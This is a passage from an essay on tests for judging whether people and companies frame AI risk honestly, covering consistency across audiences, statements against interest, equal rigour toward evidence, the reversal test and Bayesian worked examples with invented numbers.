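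An honest speaker should give **the same account to every audience**, because their beliefs about AI don't depend on who is listening, even if what they gain by sharing them often does. Altman, for example, wrote about AI self-improvement for the public but not in his written Senate testimony. This test can raise false alarms because audiences ask different questions and speakers can't cover everything, so a contradiction is much stronger evidence of a motivated framing than an omission. The test also misses people who have persuaded themselves of a convenient view, since they will repeat it everywhere.

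The speaker should also recommend **a policy that would change if the framing did**. A reader can check this by replacing the framing with its opposite, keeping the speaker's other assumptions, and seeing whether the recommendation still follows. If it does, the framing is not the real reason for it. For instance, OpenAI's rules for current AI were nearly the same under both schools of thought it described in November 2025. The test's main weakness is that some policies make sense under any forecast. Incident reporting is useful whether dangers build up slowly or arrive suddenly, so recommending it in both cases is not a sign of bad faith.

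People who believe in a danger usually propose a remedy in proportion to it. An engineer who expects a bridge to collapse closes it rather than just asking drivers to report cracks. A remedy that is too strong is just as suspicious, such as a ban on a product whose faults a refund could put right. Anthropic chose a much shorter wait than its chief executive recommended for everyone, which is the kind of gap this test picks out. But speakers often ask for what they think they can get. A campaigner who wants a ban may request an audit because legislators would pass it, and a company acting alone cannot remove a danger that its competitors also create. It is fairer to compare the danger with what speakers say they would do if they had the power.

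Another sign of honesty is that the speaker **says in advance what evidence would change their view**. Narayanan did this when he said what an AI assistant would have to do to change his mind. Kunda describes experiments in which people reasoned more carefully when they expected to justify their judgments to others, but only if they knew this before they saw the evidence. A prediction made beforehand similarly leaves less room to reinterpret the result.

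Probability theory adds a consistency check. If E is some future result, a person's present belief in a danger has to equal the average of what they would believe afterwards:

P(danger) = P(E) × P(danger given E) + P(not E) × P(danger given not E)

Suppose someone puts the danger at 20% and thinks there is a 25% chance of a bad test result, which would raise their estimate to 32%. A good result then has to lower it to 16%, because 0.25 × 32% + 0.75 × 16% = 20%. It is therefore inconsistent to say that a bad result would confirm the danger but a good one would mean nothing. The test fails when people name evidence they are sure will never appear, or explain away the evidence they named when it does appear. It can also be too hard on honest people, since the forecasters who spent eight weeks looking for decisive questions found none that would close much of the gap.

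Speakers can also show sincerity by **accepting harm to their own interests**, since people who choose their words for advantage have little reason to make statements that hurt them. Yudkowsky, for example, predicted that his own institute's research would fail. However, outsiders can easily misjudge what hurts a speaker. A strict law may burden a large company less than its smaller rivals, and a reputation for candour can be worth money. Even a real sacrifice shows only that someone believes a claim, and people have made great sacrifices for false beliefs.

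The last test is **equal rigour toward friendly and hostile evidence**. Supporters and opponents of the death penalty both failed it when they judged the study they disliked more harshly. One way to check is to imagine that the same study had found the opposite, and ask whether one would still raise the same objections. The check applies to Howard's essay, where he was sceptical of predictions about AI's limits but relied on such a prediction to argue that there was time.

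Unequal treatment is sometimes reasonable, which is the main way this test goes wrong. Suppose a claim is 90% likely to be true on earlier evidence, and studies of it get the right answer 80% of the time. A study that contradicts the claim is then wrong with probability

(0.9 × 0.2) / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8) = 69%

A study that supports the claim is wrong only about 3% of the time. The earlier evidence therefore justifies extra scrutiny of the study that contradicts the claim, but disliking the result would not be reason enough.

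### The reversal test

In *The Reversal Test* (2006), the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed a related check for a different problem, status quo bias, which is the tendency to prefer the present state of things because it is the present state. Their main example was whether people should use a safe technology to increase human intelligence.

The reversal test applies to any quantity that could be higher or lower. If someone thinks an increase would be bad, the test is to ask whether a decrease would be good. If they reject both, they need to explain why the present value is the best, because few of the possible values could be. The LessWrong page *Reversal test* gives the example of lifespan. People who object to longer lives should either welcome shorter ones or have strong reasons to think the current length is ideal.

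California's threshold of 10^26 operations is one such quantity. Someone who opposes both raising and lowering it has to explain why it should stay where it is. They may have a good reason, such as that companies have planned around it and changing it would be expensive. Bostrom and Ord accept that people can often give such a reason, so opposing both changes doesn't prove bias.

The reversal test and the test of equal rigour both check whether a person applies the same standards when the case points the other way. The reversal test covers preferences about how much of something there should be, and the test of equal rigour covers the treatment of evidence. A regulator who gives good reasons for keeping a threshold but reads only the studies that support it could pass the first test and fail the second.

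### A worked example with invented numbers

Bayes' rule shows how much each observation should change an opinion about a speaker. Call a framing honest if the speaker chose it because the evidence supports it, and rhetorical if the speaker chose it, knowingly or not, because it helps a policy. The rule is

new odds of honesty = old odds × P(observation if honest) / P(observation if rhetorical)

All the probabilities in this example are invented. The example starts at even odds, a 50% chance that the speaker is honest. The speaker then uses a framing that suits their policy. Honest speakers do this 50% of the time and rhetorical ones 90%, so the odds become 0.5/0.9, or 0.56 to 1. The chance of honesty falls to 0.56/1.56, about 36%. Each row of the table starts from that 36% and adds one more observation.

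| Further observation | Probability if honest | Probability if rhetorical | Chance of honesty afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switches framing between audiences | 10% | 40% | 12% |
| Keeps the same framing | 90% | 60% | 45% |
| Makes a costly statement against interest | 40% | 10% | 69% |
| Makes no such statement | 60% | 90% | 27% |

A convenient framing changes the estimated chance that a speaker is honest much less than a switch in framing or a statement against the speaker's interests, because many honest people also use convenient framings. If people mostly choose jobs that fit their beliefs, the share of honest speakers who use a convenient framing might be 80% instead of 50%. A convenient framing would then lower the estimated chance of honesty only from 50% to 47%.

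Self-persuasion weakens the audience test in a similar way. A speaker who believes their own rhetoric might switch framings 15% of the time rather than 40%. Seeing a switch would then lower the chance that the speaker is honest from 36% to 27%, instead of to 12%.

Combining observations by multiplication assumes that they are independent once we know whether the speaker is honest. Among honest speakers, for example, those who use a convenient framing must be no more likely than the others to change framings between audiences, and the same must hold among rhetorical speakers. This assumption often fails. If a company's chief executive and its lobbyist both switch framings because they work from the same script, counting the two switches separately would lower the chance of honesty from 36% to about 3%. The two switches are closer to one observation, which would lower it to about 12%.

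### A motivated claim can still be true

A claim can be true even if the speaker is probably being dishonest. Rejecting it because of its source is called the genetic fallacy. For example, a company that sells smoke alarms is right that houses burn down, even though it has an interest in telling people so.

A speaker's motives affect only how much weight their assertion deserves. Suppose a claim is 30% likely to be true before anyone speaks. If an honest expert would assert it four times as often when it is true as when it is false, hearing the expert assert it raises the probability to 63%. A rhetorical speaker who would make the claim whether or not it was true gives no evidence by asserting it, so the probability stays at 30%. It would fall below 30% only if the speaker were more likely to make the claim when it was false.

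A writer's motive hardly matters when readers can check the argument themselves. Anyone who knows what share of AI research is coding can calculate how much the research would speed up if coding became faster, and an AI company and its critics would get the same answer. Motives matter much more for evidence that readers cannot see, such as the material that Anthropic removed from METR's published assessment.
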